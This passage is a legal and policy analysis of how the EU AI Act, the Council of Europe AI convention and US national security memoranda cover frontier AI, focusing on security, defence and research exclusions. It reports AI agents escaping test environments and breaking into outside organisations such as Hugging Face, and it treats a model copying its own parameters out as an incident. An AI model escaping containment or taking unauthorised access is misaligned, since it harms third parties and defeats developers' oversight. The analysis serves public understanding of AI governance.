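- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The AI Office counts serious security breaches as incidents, including when a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control.

A provider can contest the presumption by showing, for example, that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk rather than disproving it. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

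The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The notification must include this estimate and the method used to make it. The EU should therefore learn of the model in Case A, which took thirty times the threshold, around the start of training. But the guidelines address companies that train models for the EU market, so a developer that has not decided whether to sell there could argue that it has nothing to notify yet.

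### How the AI Office can examine a model

The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Acting through the AI Office, it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or recall the model from the market. It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must protect trade secrets and public security when handling the information it obtains, which partly answers the objection that supervision would expose sensitive work.

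The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be the most likely way for it to learn of a model that a developer has failed to notify. In September, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

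The Office has strong powers but a small staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. For now, the Office probably depends heavily on what developers choose to document.

### Research and testing before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is marketed or put into service. This seems to conflict with the Commission's statement to Soares, reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired.

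The two positions are compatible if the provider markets the model. The provider must then have managed the risks throughout development, and the AI Office can ask how it did so. If the model never reaches the market, Article 2(8) keeps its development outside the Act. The hard case is an accident during testing, before anyone knows whether the provider will market the model.

Such accidents have already happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.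 The AI Office asked for more information because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considered it a stretch to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

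Scannell's argument is stronger on the text. The Act defines marketing as supply in the course of a commercial activity, and an escape is not supply. Article 2(8) does keep "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but that phrase fits a planned trial better than a failed attempt to keep a test closed. The Commission's position is stronger if the developer later releases the same model, because the accident is then part of a life cycle that the AI Office supervises. The Commission already treats some of these accidents as reportable. Soares writes that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

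### Models used only inside a company

A developer can also use a finished model without releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Developers may use their most capable models to design and train the next generation, and an accident or a hidden flaw at that stage could affect every later model.

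According to Recital 97, the model duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential in this way or that affect people's rights in the EU.

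Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, builds a broader case for covering internal use:

1. A company that starts using its own AI system in the EU puts that system into service.
2. A model needs tools, permissions and other software to do useful internal work, so it is nearly always part of a system.
3. Recital 97 treats a provider's own model as being on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

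The model duties would then apply even though no customer ever sees the model. Pistillo adds that the alternative would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the strongest general-purpose ones.

The case for coverage faces serious objections. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them "on the market". The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The third step of the argument also relies on a recital that goes on to exempt purely internal processes. Pistillo finds the case for coverage more persuasive but calls the question open, which seems right.

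#### When internal research is exempt

Even if the Act generally covers internal use, Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research develops or improves a product and can happen at full industrial scale.

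By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study misbehaviour would be exempt, but a model that improves the training of the company's next commercial model would not. The scale part of this test does not transfer well, as Pistillo acknowledges, because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Purpose is a better guide, although a general discovery may become part of a product within a year.

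Geography also limits the Act's reach. If a developer trains a model in California and only its staff in the United States use it, the developer has neither supplied nor used the model in the EU. Sending the results to a European office might bring an internal system under the Act's rule on foreign output, but that rule does not mention models.

None of these gaps depends on a security purpose. A company with an unreleased model can stay outside the Act without claiming a military or security purpose, and repealing Article 2(3) would not change that. The research exclusion also ends when the model goes on sale, while the security exclusion lasts as long as the use remains exclusively military or for national security.

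### Who is responsible for a modified model

Armed forces can adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. If the original developer or someone acting on its behalf makes the changes, the European Commission regards the result as the same model at a later stage of its life cycle, so the developer's duties continue.

If another organisation makes the changes, it becomes the provider of a new model only if those changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its *General FAQ* confirms the figure and describes it as a high threshold that only exceptional modifications will meet. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

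In Case B, the extra training took 6×10^24 operations, which is 2 per cent of the original 3×10^26 and far below the one-third that the rule requires. An independent contractor or a ministry that did this training would therefore not normally become a provider.

The guidelines contain a fallback that reverses this result. If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24, which Case B exceeds. A contractor that knows less about the model it is changing could therefore have more duties, although one with enough technical information could usually estimate the compute and avoid them.

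Compute is also a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. If a developer has trained its public model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, a contractor could remove those refusals with far less than a third of the original compute. Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly alters the systemic risk. But the Commission would first have to find out about the change, and a contractor below the threshold has no duty to report it.

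### The models in the three cases

The model in Case A is on the EU market if the company sells it to the public there, and its training compute puts it far above the systemic-risk threshold. The company must meet all the model duties, and the defence sale does not change that. The AI Office can evaluate the model but cannot use the Act to supervise how the ministry uses it for military work. The company's duty to report serious incidents might cover an accident the model caused inside the ministry, but the company would have to learn of it first, and the ministry could cite national security and refuse to give details.

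In Case B, the result depends on who does the extra training. If the company does it, the defence version remains part of the Case A model under the Commission's approach, and the company must manage that version's risks too. The company or the ministry could reply that the first part of Article 2(3) protects this version. If the ministry or an independent contractor does the training, it will normally have no model duties, because 2 per cent is too small a change. The company remains responsible for the original model, but nobody has to evaluate the new version or report on it to the AI Office. Who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the model's parameters, so the company could still be responsible for a version that the ministry trains through the company's online service.

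The compute threshold does not bring the contractor's version back under the Act. The guidelines count the compute used to produce the existing parameters, so the version in Case B would easily qualify for the presumption of systemic risk. But that presumption creates duties only for a provider, and this version has no provider.

The model in Case C reaches fifty times the threshold, but the duties on general-purpose models do not apply because the state never places it on a market. If the state is an EU member and builds the model into a system for its tax authority, the model might count as placed on the market under Recital 97, and the duties would then apply. A state outside the EU that uses its model only within its own territory has no such link to the Act.

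The dispute over "systems" and "models" would matter most in a variation on Case C in which a contractor trains a frontier model at its own expense and sells it only to European defence ministries. The contractor would have supplied a general-purpose model commercially in the EU, so on the literal reading it would have to notify the Commission and let the AI Office evaluate the model. Its best defence would be the first part of Article 2(3), and only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

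## The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first binding international treaty on AI. It places duties on states, whereas the EU AI Act mainly regulates suppliers. Article 3 of the convention contains separate exclusions for national security, national defence and research.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is not part of the EU. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the negotiations on the AI treaty.

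### What the treaty requires and who has joined it

The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which negotiators agreed that March, is short and general. It requires each party to protect human rights and democratic processes throughout the life of AI systems, give people remedies when AI violates their rights, take measures to identify and reduce risks, and assess whether any uses need a ban.

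States have a lot of freedom in how they comply with the treaty. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) accepts existing laws, administrative measures and even non-binding guidance. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is the best public evidence of what the drafters meant.

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and is not yet in force. By late October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Law Gazette reports that entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty needs at least four more ratifications, including three by member states.

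The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. No EU member state has signed separately. The EU ratified only for matters within its own powers, and national security remains the responsibility of its member states, so this ratification would probably do little to bring a French or German intelligence service under the treaty even if Article 3 had no exclusions.

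The United Kingdom signed on the first day but has set no date for ratification. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saw "no significant obstacles" but described the necessary work as extensive, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones asked for a date in the House of Lords that month and again in June, but ministers gave none either time (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026; Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

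The United States also signed on the first day and has not ratified. China has not signed. Developers in these two countries build most frontier models, so the treaty would directly cover little frontier development even if it entered into force with its most likely members.

### How the three exclusions work

#### National security

Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The exclusion is optional, so a party could still apply the treaty to its intelligence services. It comes with an "understanding" that the activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions and processes.

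The convention's phrase "related to" is looser than the EU AI Act's "exclusively". The explanatory report narrows the exclusion, saying it applies "only if and insofar" as the activity relates to protecting national security. A dual-use system therefore stays within the treaty for its other purposes. If an intelligence agency and a hospital used the same image-recognition system, the hospital's use would still be covered. As in the EU AI Act, the exclusion applies whether a public body or a company does the security work.

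The treaty offers less protection than the EU's AI Act where policing overlaps with national security. The Council of Europe treats ordinary law enforcement, including work against threats to public security, as covered by the treaty only where national security interests "are not at stake". The European Commission treats every law enforcement use as covered by the AI Act. Police use of face recognition against a suspected terrorist cell could therefore be covered by the Act but not by the treaty.

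A party may exempt activities that protect "its" security, so the exclusion does not obviously cover a company in one country that builds phone-surveillance software for another country's secret service. The company's government might argue that helping an ally also protects its own security. The explanatory report does not address this question.

#### National defence

Article 3(4) reads in full: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It gives parties no choice and sets no conditions.

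The convention treats defence differently because Article 1(d) of the Statute of the Council of Europe, the organisation's founding treaty, puts national defence outside the organisation's scope. The drafters copied that wording and added that international law still covers military AI. The defence exclusion therefore rests on the limits of the organisation's powers, and the EU makes a similar argument for its own exclusion. The Statute has no equivalent clause for national security, so the negotiators had to decide how far to exclude it.

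The Council of Europe's Statute may not have required the drafters to exclude defence. The European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, applies to armed forces and has an article on what states may do in wartime. A committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, wanted to delete the defence exclusion in Article 3(4). The committee's report on the treaty, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), also recalls that the Assembly called for rules on autonomous weapons in 2023, partly on human rights grounds. But the Assembly thought that the parties to a United Nations weapons convention should negotiate those rules. That supports the view that the Council of Europe is the wrong place to regulate weapons, but it is a less persuasive reason to exclude other military uses of AI, such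 as a defence ministry's translation software.

The defence exclusion is also vaguer than the one for national security. The explanatory report discusses dual-use systems only in relation to national security, and its paragraph on defence has no similar "insofar" clause. The EU AI Act probably covers a defence ministry that uses AI to rank applicants for civilian office jobs, but under the treaty a government could argue that staffing the ministry is a matter relating to national defence. A narrower reading would fit the treaty's broad purpose better, but the text does not require it.

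Governments therefore have a reason to describe work as defence when they could also call it national security. Many could, because intelligence agencies often belong to defence ministries. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Department of Defense. If the United States ratified the treaty and classed the agency's work as defence, even the "understanding" about human rights and democratic institutions would not apply to that work, although the country's other treaties would still bind it.

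#### Research

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is made available, the Council of Europe expects its design and development to comply "in principle" as well, including work done before release.

This exception for risky testing is useful for frontier AI because it depends on whether a test has the potential to interfere with rights. Under the EU Act, the dispute over escaped AI agents depended instead on whether a model had reached the market. A test in which an agent could reach strangers' private data would probably meet the treaty's condition, even if the developer never planned to sell the model.

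The research exclusion also preserves one duty of international cooperation. Under Article 25(2), parties must exchange relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights and democracy, including risks found in research, but only "as appropriate", which gives governments a lot of discretion. Other governments could still learn of an accident in a civilian laboratory this way. The duty would not cover the same accident in a defence laboratory, because the defence exclusion in Article 3(4) does not preserve it.

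### The choice over private companies

Most frontier developers are companies, and the treaty treats them differently depending on whom they work for. Under Article 3(1)(a), the treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires a state only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose.

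Each state declares how it will address the risks from private companies' AI activities. It can apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures", which, according to the explanatory report, may be voluntary. It can change its declaration at any time. The drafters expected states that chose the weaker option to do more as their own regulation developed, but the treaty sets no deadline for doing so.

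The three declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database already differ. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and duties to private actors. Ukraine will take other, unspecified measures. The EU will rely on the AI Act and other relevant EU law. In the EU, companies' duties under the treaty will therefore have largely the same limits as their duties under the Act, including the Article 2(3) exclusion. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to declare their approach. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the extent of the UK's coverage of private companies was "still an open question".

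This choice adds a gap unrelated to security. If a country with a large AI industry joined and relied on voluntary commitments, a company there could train a frontier model for the public without any binding duty deriving from the treaty. If the company then adapted the model under contract for the army, it would be acting on behalf of a public authority, so Article 3(1)(a) would normally apply in full, but Article 3(4) would exclude the work. The treaty's strongest duties for companies therefore apply mainly to civilian government contracts.

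Ævarsdóttir's committee called the different treatment of companies a "significant loophole". Before the final round of talks, the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that limiting the treaty to public authorities and their contractors would contradict its purpose. The negotiators' compromise formally avoids this limit, since every party must do something about private companies.

### How the security wording changed

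Negotiators began with a "zero draft" written by the committee's chair. Researchers obtained the revised version of January 2023 and described it in *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*. That version covered both public and private actors and expressly excluded AI used for national defence. Its preamble listed "economic, security and other interests" for states to take into account.

By December 2023 national security had become one of the main disagreements. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that month had four options for it, besides a separate defence exclusion:

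- **Option A** let a party leave out AI that protected "essential" national security interests, including through foreign intelligence work, if the activities respected international law and democratic institutions.
- **Option A2** was similar but did not mention democratic institutions.
- **Option B** protected any measure that a party "determines" is necessary for its national security, consistent with its obligations under international law.
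- **Option C** let a party restrict particular provisions where this was necessary for essential national security interests and consistent with international law.

Option B was close to a self-judging clause. Option C was the narrowest, because the treaty would still have applied and a government would have had to show why a restriction was necessary.

The final text follows Option A, but its exclusions are wider in several ways. It drops the word "essential" and covers activities "related to" protecting national security, whereas Option A covered AI used "to protect" it. Option A also excluded activities "if" they respected international law, which suggests that the treaty would have applied to unlawful surveillance. The final text replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which a government could argue expresses an expectation rather than a condition. It also excludes national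 defence "matters", the Statute's broader term, where Option A excluded AI "used for purposes pertaining to national defence".

It is unclear which governments wanted these changes, because the December draft does not attribute its options to anyone and the group that settled the wording admitted only potential parties to the treaty. Ævarsdóttir, who attended the wider meetings for the Assembly, writes that the group reached the compromises on scope "at the very last stages". The full committee then had no time for proper debate. Civil society groups evidently saw the United States as an obstacle. They wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken that if parts of the treaty conflicted with US law, the US should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. Their letter does not prove that the US wrote Article 3(2).

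The final treaty also ruled out the solution in that letter. It allows no reservations except one for federal systems, so a government that wanted a security exemption needed one in the text that applied to all parties.

One argument for accepting the wider wording is that stricter terms attract fewer ratifications, a pattern that the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes as common in human rights treaties. Without Article 3(2), the United States and others might have abandoned the treaty before the signing ceremony. So far, though, the treaty has received many signatures and one ratification, even with flexible terms. That may reflect the work of implementation more than any objection to the terms, but it weakens the claim that concessions on scope would lead states to join quickly.

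### Whether other human rights treaties fill the gap

The critics' main legal objection was that the exclusion is inconsistent with the Council of Europe's own human rights law. In a statement published by ECNL, the Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations there, pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights has no blanket exemption for national security. The European Convention lets states restrict certain rights for security reasons. For example, a state may intercept a suspect's calls if a law clearly allows it and the interception is necessary and proportionate. The state remains bound by the European Convention and has to justify the restriction.

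The groups therefore proposed two alternatives, set out in a position paper by ECNL (2023). The AI treaty could leave national security unmentioned, so that national courts would weigh it under existing human rights law, or it could mention security only as a ground for restricting rights. The Assembly's committee took the second approach. Its replacement for Article 3(2) resembled Option C but also covered defence, allowing a party to restrict the treaty's application if its activities were "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests". Governments adopted neither this text nor the deletion of Article 3(4).

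One defence of the convention's national security exclusion is that it removes no human rights. The convention creates no new human rights, and Article 21 preserves every right people have under other law. The explanatory report repeats the usual requirements that security measures interfering with rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate where the relevant treaty requires it. An intelligence agency that uses AI to read people's messages remains subject to the same human rights law as before, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled on secret surveillance many times.

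This reply is correct about human rights but misses most of what the treaty would add. The treaty's new duties are to act before anyone is harmed, by assessing risks, monitoring and documenting them, testing systems before first use where appropriate, and giving information to authorised bodies. Human rights courts mostly act after the event and usually need a victim who knows, or at least suspects, what happened. A person whom an AI system wrongly places on a secret watch list may never find out. If a military model has a hidden flaw that makes it unreliable in a crisis, there may be no human rights case to bring until the flaw has caused deaths.

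The strength of the remaining law also differs between countries. The Strasbourg court can hear complaints against the UK or Norway, but not against the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Uruguay. The explanatory report also cites other treaties, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but that covenant has no court like the one in Strasbourg. For European states, the objection is therefore mostly about the loss of preventive safeguards, while for the others it is also about weaker review after harm occurs.

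### What the Conference of the Parties could examine

A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will monitor how the treaty is implemented. Each party must report to it, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address risks from private companies. The Conference can identify problems, recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, propose amendments and help settle disputes. This form of international review combines reporting with the possibility of peer review.

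The Conference cannot inspect a laboratory or order a government to hand over information. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* quotes lawyers at Bird & Bird, who saw "no strict enforcement criteria" and expected this to limit the treaty's effect. Each party must set up or choose a national body to oversee compliance. The Assembly's committee proposed giving these bodies powers to investigate and act on complaints. It also wanted a duty to protect whistleblowers, which had appeared in brackets in the December 2023 draft, but the final text has no whistleblower article.

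Parties' reports under the Convention would leave out excluded work. A party need not apply "this Convention" to its national security activities, so it need not report on them, and defence matters are outside the treaty entirely. A government could therefore submit a complete and honest report that omits its largest AI programme, if that programme is for national security or defence.

The Conference could still examine how governments decide what the national security exclusion covers. It decides the format of the reports, so it could ask each party how it defines national security, who makes that decision, and how it treats systems used for both police and intelligence work. Parties could answer these questions without revealing secret details. The Conference could also recommend a narrow reading of "related to". But the parties must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, and those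 rules govern how it sets the reporting format, so one reluctant government could delay or weaken such questions.

Any review is some years away. If the last necessary ratification arrived at the end of 2026, the treaty would enter into force in spring 2027 and the first reports would be due by spring 2029.

### The five questions

| Question | National security | National defence | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
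| What triggers it? | The purpose of protecting the party's own security | The subject matter | The stage: nobody has made the system available for use |
| Must the security purpose be exclusive? | No, but other purposes stay covered | Unclear | No security purpose needed |
| Who decides? | In practice, the party | In practice, the party | In practice, the party |
| Which stages does it cover? | All | All | Research and development before availability |
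| What duties remain? | Other international law; respect for democratic institutions | Other international law | Other law; exchange of information on risks |

The third question is the least settled. Negotiators did not adopt Option B, which included the words "it determines", so Article 3(2) is not self-judging on its face. Another party could object in the Conference that a government had applied the exclusion too broadly. But the Conference can only make recommendations and encourage a friendly settlement, so a government that insisted on its own view would face political pressure but no binding decision.

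### The three cases

The treaty has no compute thresholds and no separate rules for models. It defines only AI systems, but the explanatory report counts "model building" and the fine-tuning of existing models as part of a system's lifecycle. The treaty therefore covers training unless an exclusion applies.

In Case A, the company's civilian work falls under Article 3(1)(b), and its duties depend on where it is based. In the EU it would have to comply with the AI Act, as it must already. In Norway the treaty's own principles would apply to it, while in a country that chose voluntary measures it might have no binding duties at all. The sale to the defence ministry falls outside the treaty as a defence matter, but the company could hardly use that sale to exempt a model it also sells to the public.

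The treaty excludes almost all of Case B. A contractor that carries out the further training for a defence ministry acts on behalf of a public authority, and Article 3(4) excludes both the training and the military use. If the ministry later lent the system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the treaty would apply to that use. The government would have to ensure that the police had assessed the risks, perhaps without any documents from the original military project.

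The treaty goes further than the EU AI Act in Case C. Article 3(1)(a) covers public authorities whether or not they have customers, so a party that trained a frontier model and used it to assess tax returns or welfare claims would have to manage the risks and report on its measures to the Conference. The research exclusion would cover the training only until the model became available for use, and would not cover tests that could interfere with people's rights. If the party also used the model for intelligence, it could exempt only that use.

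If a state used a model only for military planning, it would have no obligations under the convention for that model. The hardest case is a model that a government trains with no declared purpose and keeps in a laboratory. The government could rely on the research exclusion for years, and then on the defence exclusion once the army began to use the model, without having to tell the other parties that the model existed.

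## US federal guidance for national security systems

The United States has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. Federal agencies follow internal guidance on their own use of AI. Most government systems come under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum does not apply to AI that is part of a "national security system". Those systems have separate rules, which President Donald Trump replaced in June 2026.

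The exclusion in M-25-21 determines which of two domestic regimes applies to an AI system. Neither regime gives other states or international bodies a role in checking American AI, so the exclusion works differently from those in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention.

M-25-21 sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and give affected people a way to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. An agency avoids these modest requirements when it classes a system as a national security system.

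### What counts as a national security system

Congress defined the term in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, a law on protecting government computers. A national security system is an information system that an agency, or a contractor or other body on its behalf, uses or operates, and whose function, operation or use involves one of the following:

- intelligence activities
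- cryptologic activities related to national security
- command and control of military forces
- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon
- other work that is critical to carrying out military or intelligence missions directly.

A system also qualifies, whatever it does, if the government keeps it under the procedures for classified information at all times.

The last of the five functions excludes routine administration such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. If the Pentagon used an unclassified tool to rank applicants for civilian office jobs, M-25-21 would normally apply. Similarly, the EU AI Act would probably apply to a European defence ministry that did the same.

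The exception for routine administration does not apply to classified systems. The same assistant for summarising supply contracts could fall under M-25-21 on an ordinary office network and under the national security rules on a classified one. The definition also does not require a system to be used exclusively for national security. A system that "involves" intelligence activities qualifies even if it has other uses, so a dual-use system can fall entirely outside the civilian rules.

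Each agency decides which of its own systems meet the definition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards body, published a checklist in 2003 to help agencies decide, but no outside body has to approve their decisions. Congress or an agency's inspector general can later question a doubtful classification if they learn of it.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. An accompanying framework set limits on AI in national security systems. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the framework had three parts: prohibited uses, high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and minimum practices for managing risk.

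The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech. It also barred them from removing human control over steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It allowed uses on the high-impact list, such as using biometrics to identify a person in real time for military action, if the agency first assessed the risks and tested the system.

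National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The rescission took effect immediately, but the main replacement policy was not due for another 90 days. Agencies' own policies presumably remained in force in the meantime, since NSPM-11 directs agencies to update them only after the new guidance appears. Conduct banned by the 2024 list may still be unlawful under the Constitution and surveillance statutes, though these were not written as rules for AI and do not cover everything on the list.

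### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the "national security enterprise", meaning the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or otherwise has a national security role. This actor trigger is wider than the category of national security systems, so the two tracks overlap. The Pentagon's recruitment tool, for example, would have to comply with both M-25-21 and the general policies in NSPM-11.

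#### Assurance and accountability

Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. NSPM-11 defines robustness as a system's ability to keep performing outside its intended operating conditions, steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability as people's ability to monitor it and correct it when necessary. These are sensible aims for frontier AI, and the memorandum directs agencies to test for them and fund research on them. But it sets no pass mark and does not specify who can stop a deployment if a model fails.

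NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that nobody uses AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance prohibition mostly restates existing law. Under its final clause, the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a person harmed by a breach cannot sue on the basis of NSPM-11 alone.

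The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and analyzing malfunctions and attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. The memorandum does not require agencies to report AI accidents, though the classified annex or the governance policy may.

#### Control over suppliers

The memorandum's most distinctive provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no commercial entity is able to prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether approval would allow a shutdown or only a modification. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies "without prior approval" to all of these actions.

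This rule has a good military reason, since an army cannot rely on software that a supplier, or a hacker who has broken into the supplier, can turn off during a battle. But it also slows down safety repairs, because a developer that discovered its model could be tricked into leaking secrets would need permission before changing the military's copy. The rule's effect on a model's trained refusals is uncertain. A government lawyer could argue that training a model to decline certain requests gives its developer a way to "prevent use", even if the developer never touches the model after delivery.

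Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers companies working as subcontractors. The Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence apply it to sensitive systems in their own fields, and the heads of other agencies apply it to the national security systems they run. These officials can grant waivers of up to a year and must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. On its face, the rule could also be used against a company whose models repeatedly proved unreliable, because reliability is one of the memorandum's policies.

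### What has followed

The 90-day deadline fell on 3 September 2026 and a second, 120-day deadline on 3 October. NSPM-11 treats the publication of the resulting documents differently:

| Document | Who writes it | Due in 2026 | What NSPM-11 provides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September | Nothing |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the director of OMB | 3 September | Nothing |
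| Classified annex | Not specified | 3 September | Secret |
| Strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and director of the National Security Agency | 3 October | Publication after White House review |
| Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Publication after review, "where appropriate" |

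The governance policy matters most for the two-track design. In writing it, the budget office and an interagency committee that sets security rules for national security systems must include reporting requirements and "maximize consistency" with civilian guidance such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". Following this requirement closely would bring much of the civilian regime into national security work, but the qualifier "to the extent appropriate" could be used to leave most of it out.

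By early December 2026, neither the governance policy nor a revised weapons directive appeared to be public. The government may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished either document and kept it internal. Outsiders cannot know whether the annex exists.

#### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons with autonomous functions, including those that can select and attack targets without further human action. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use,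 although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive is about weapons, so it covers only a small part of what armed forces do with general-purpose models. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, or to a model that drafts battle plans for officers to consider, since such a model is not a weapon system.

A week after Trump ordered the revision, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if a new version shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposed a more modest revision, because people routinely confuse the existing categories, which also fit newer platforms poorly.

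The Pentagon has meanwhile moved ahead with autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo on a new headquarters that will bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January and to have the command partly working by October 2027. Under the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. If the revised directive stays internal, the public will be able to judge the new command only against the 2023 rules.

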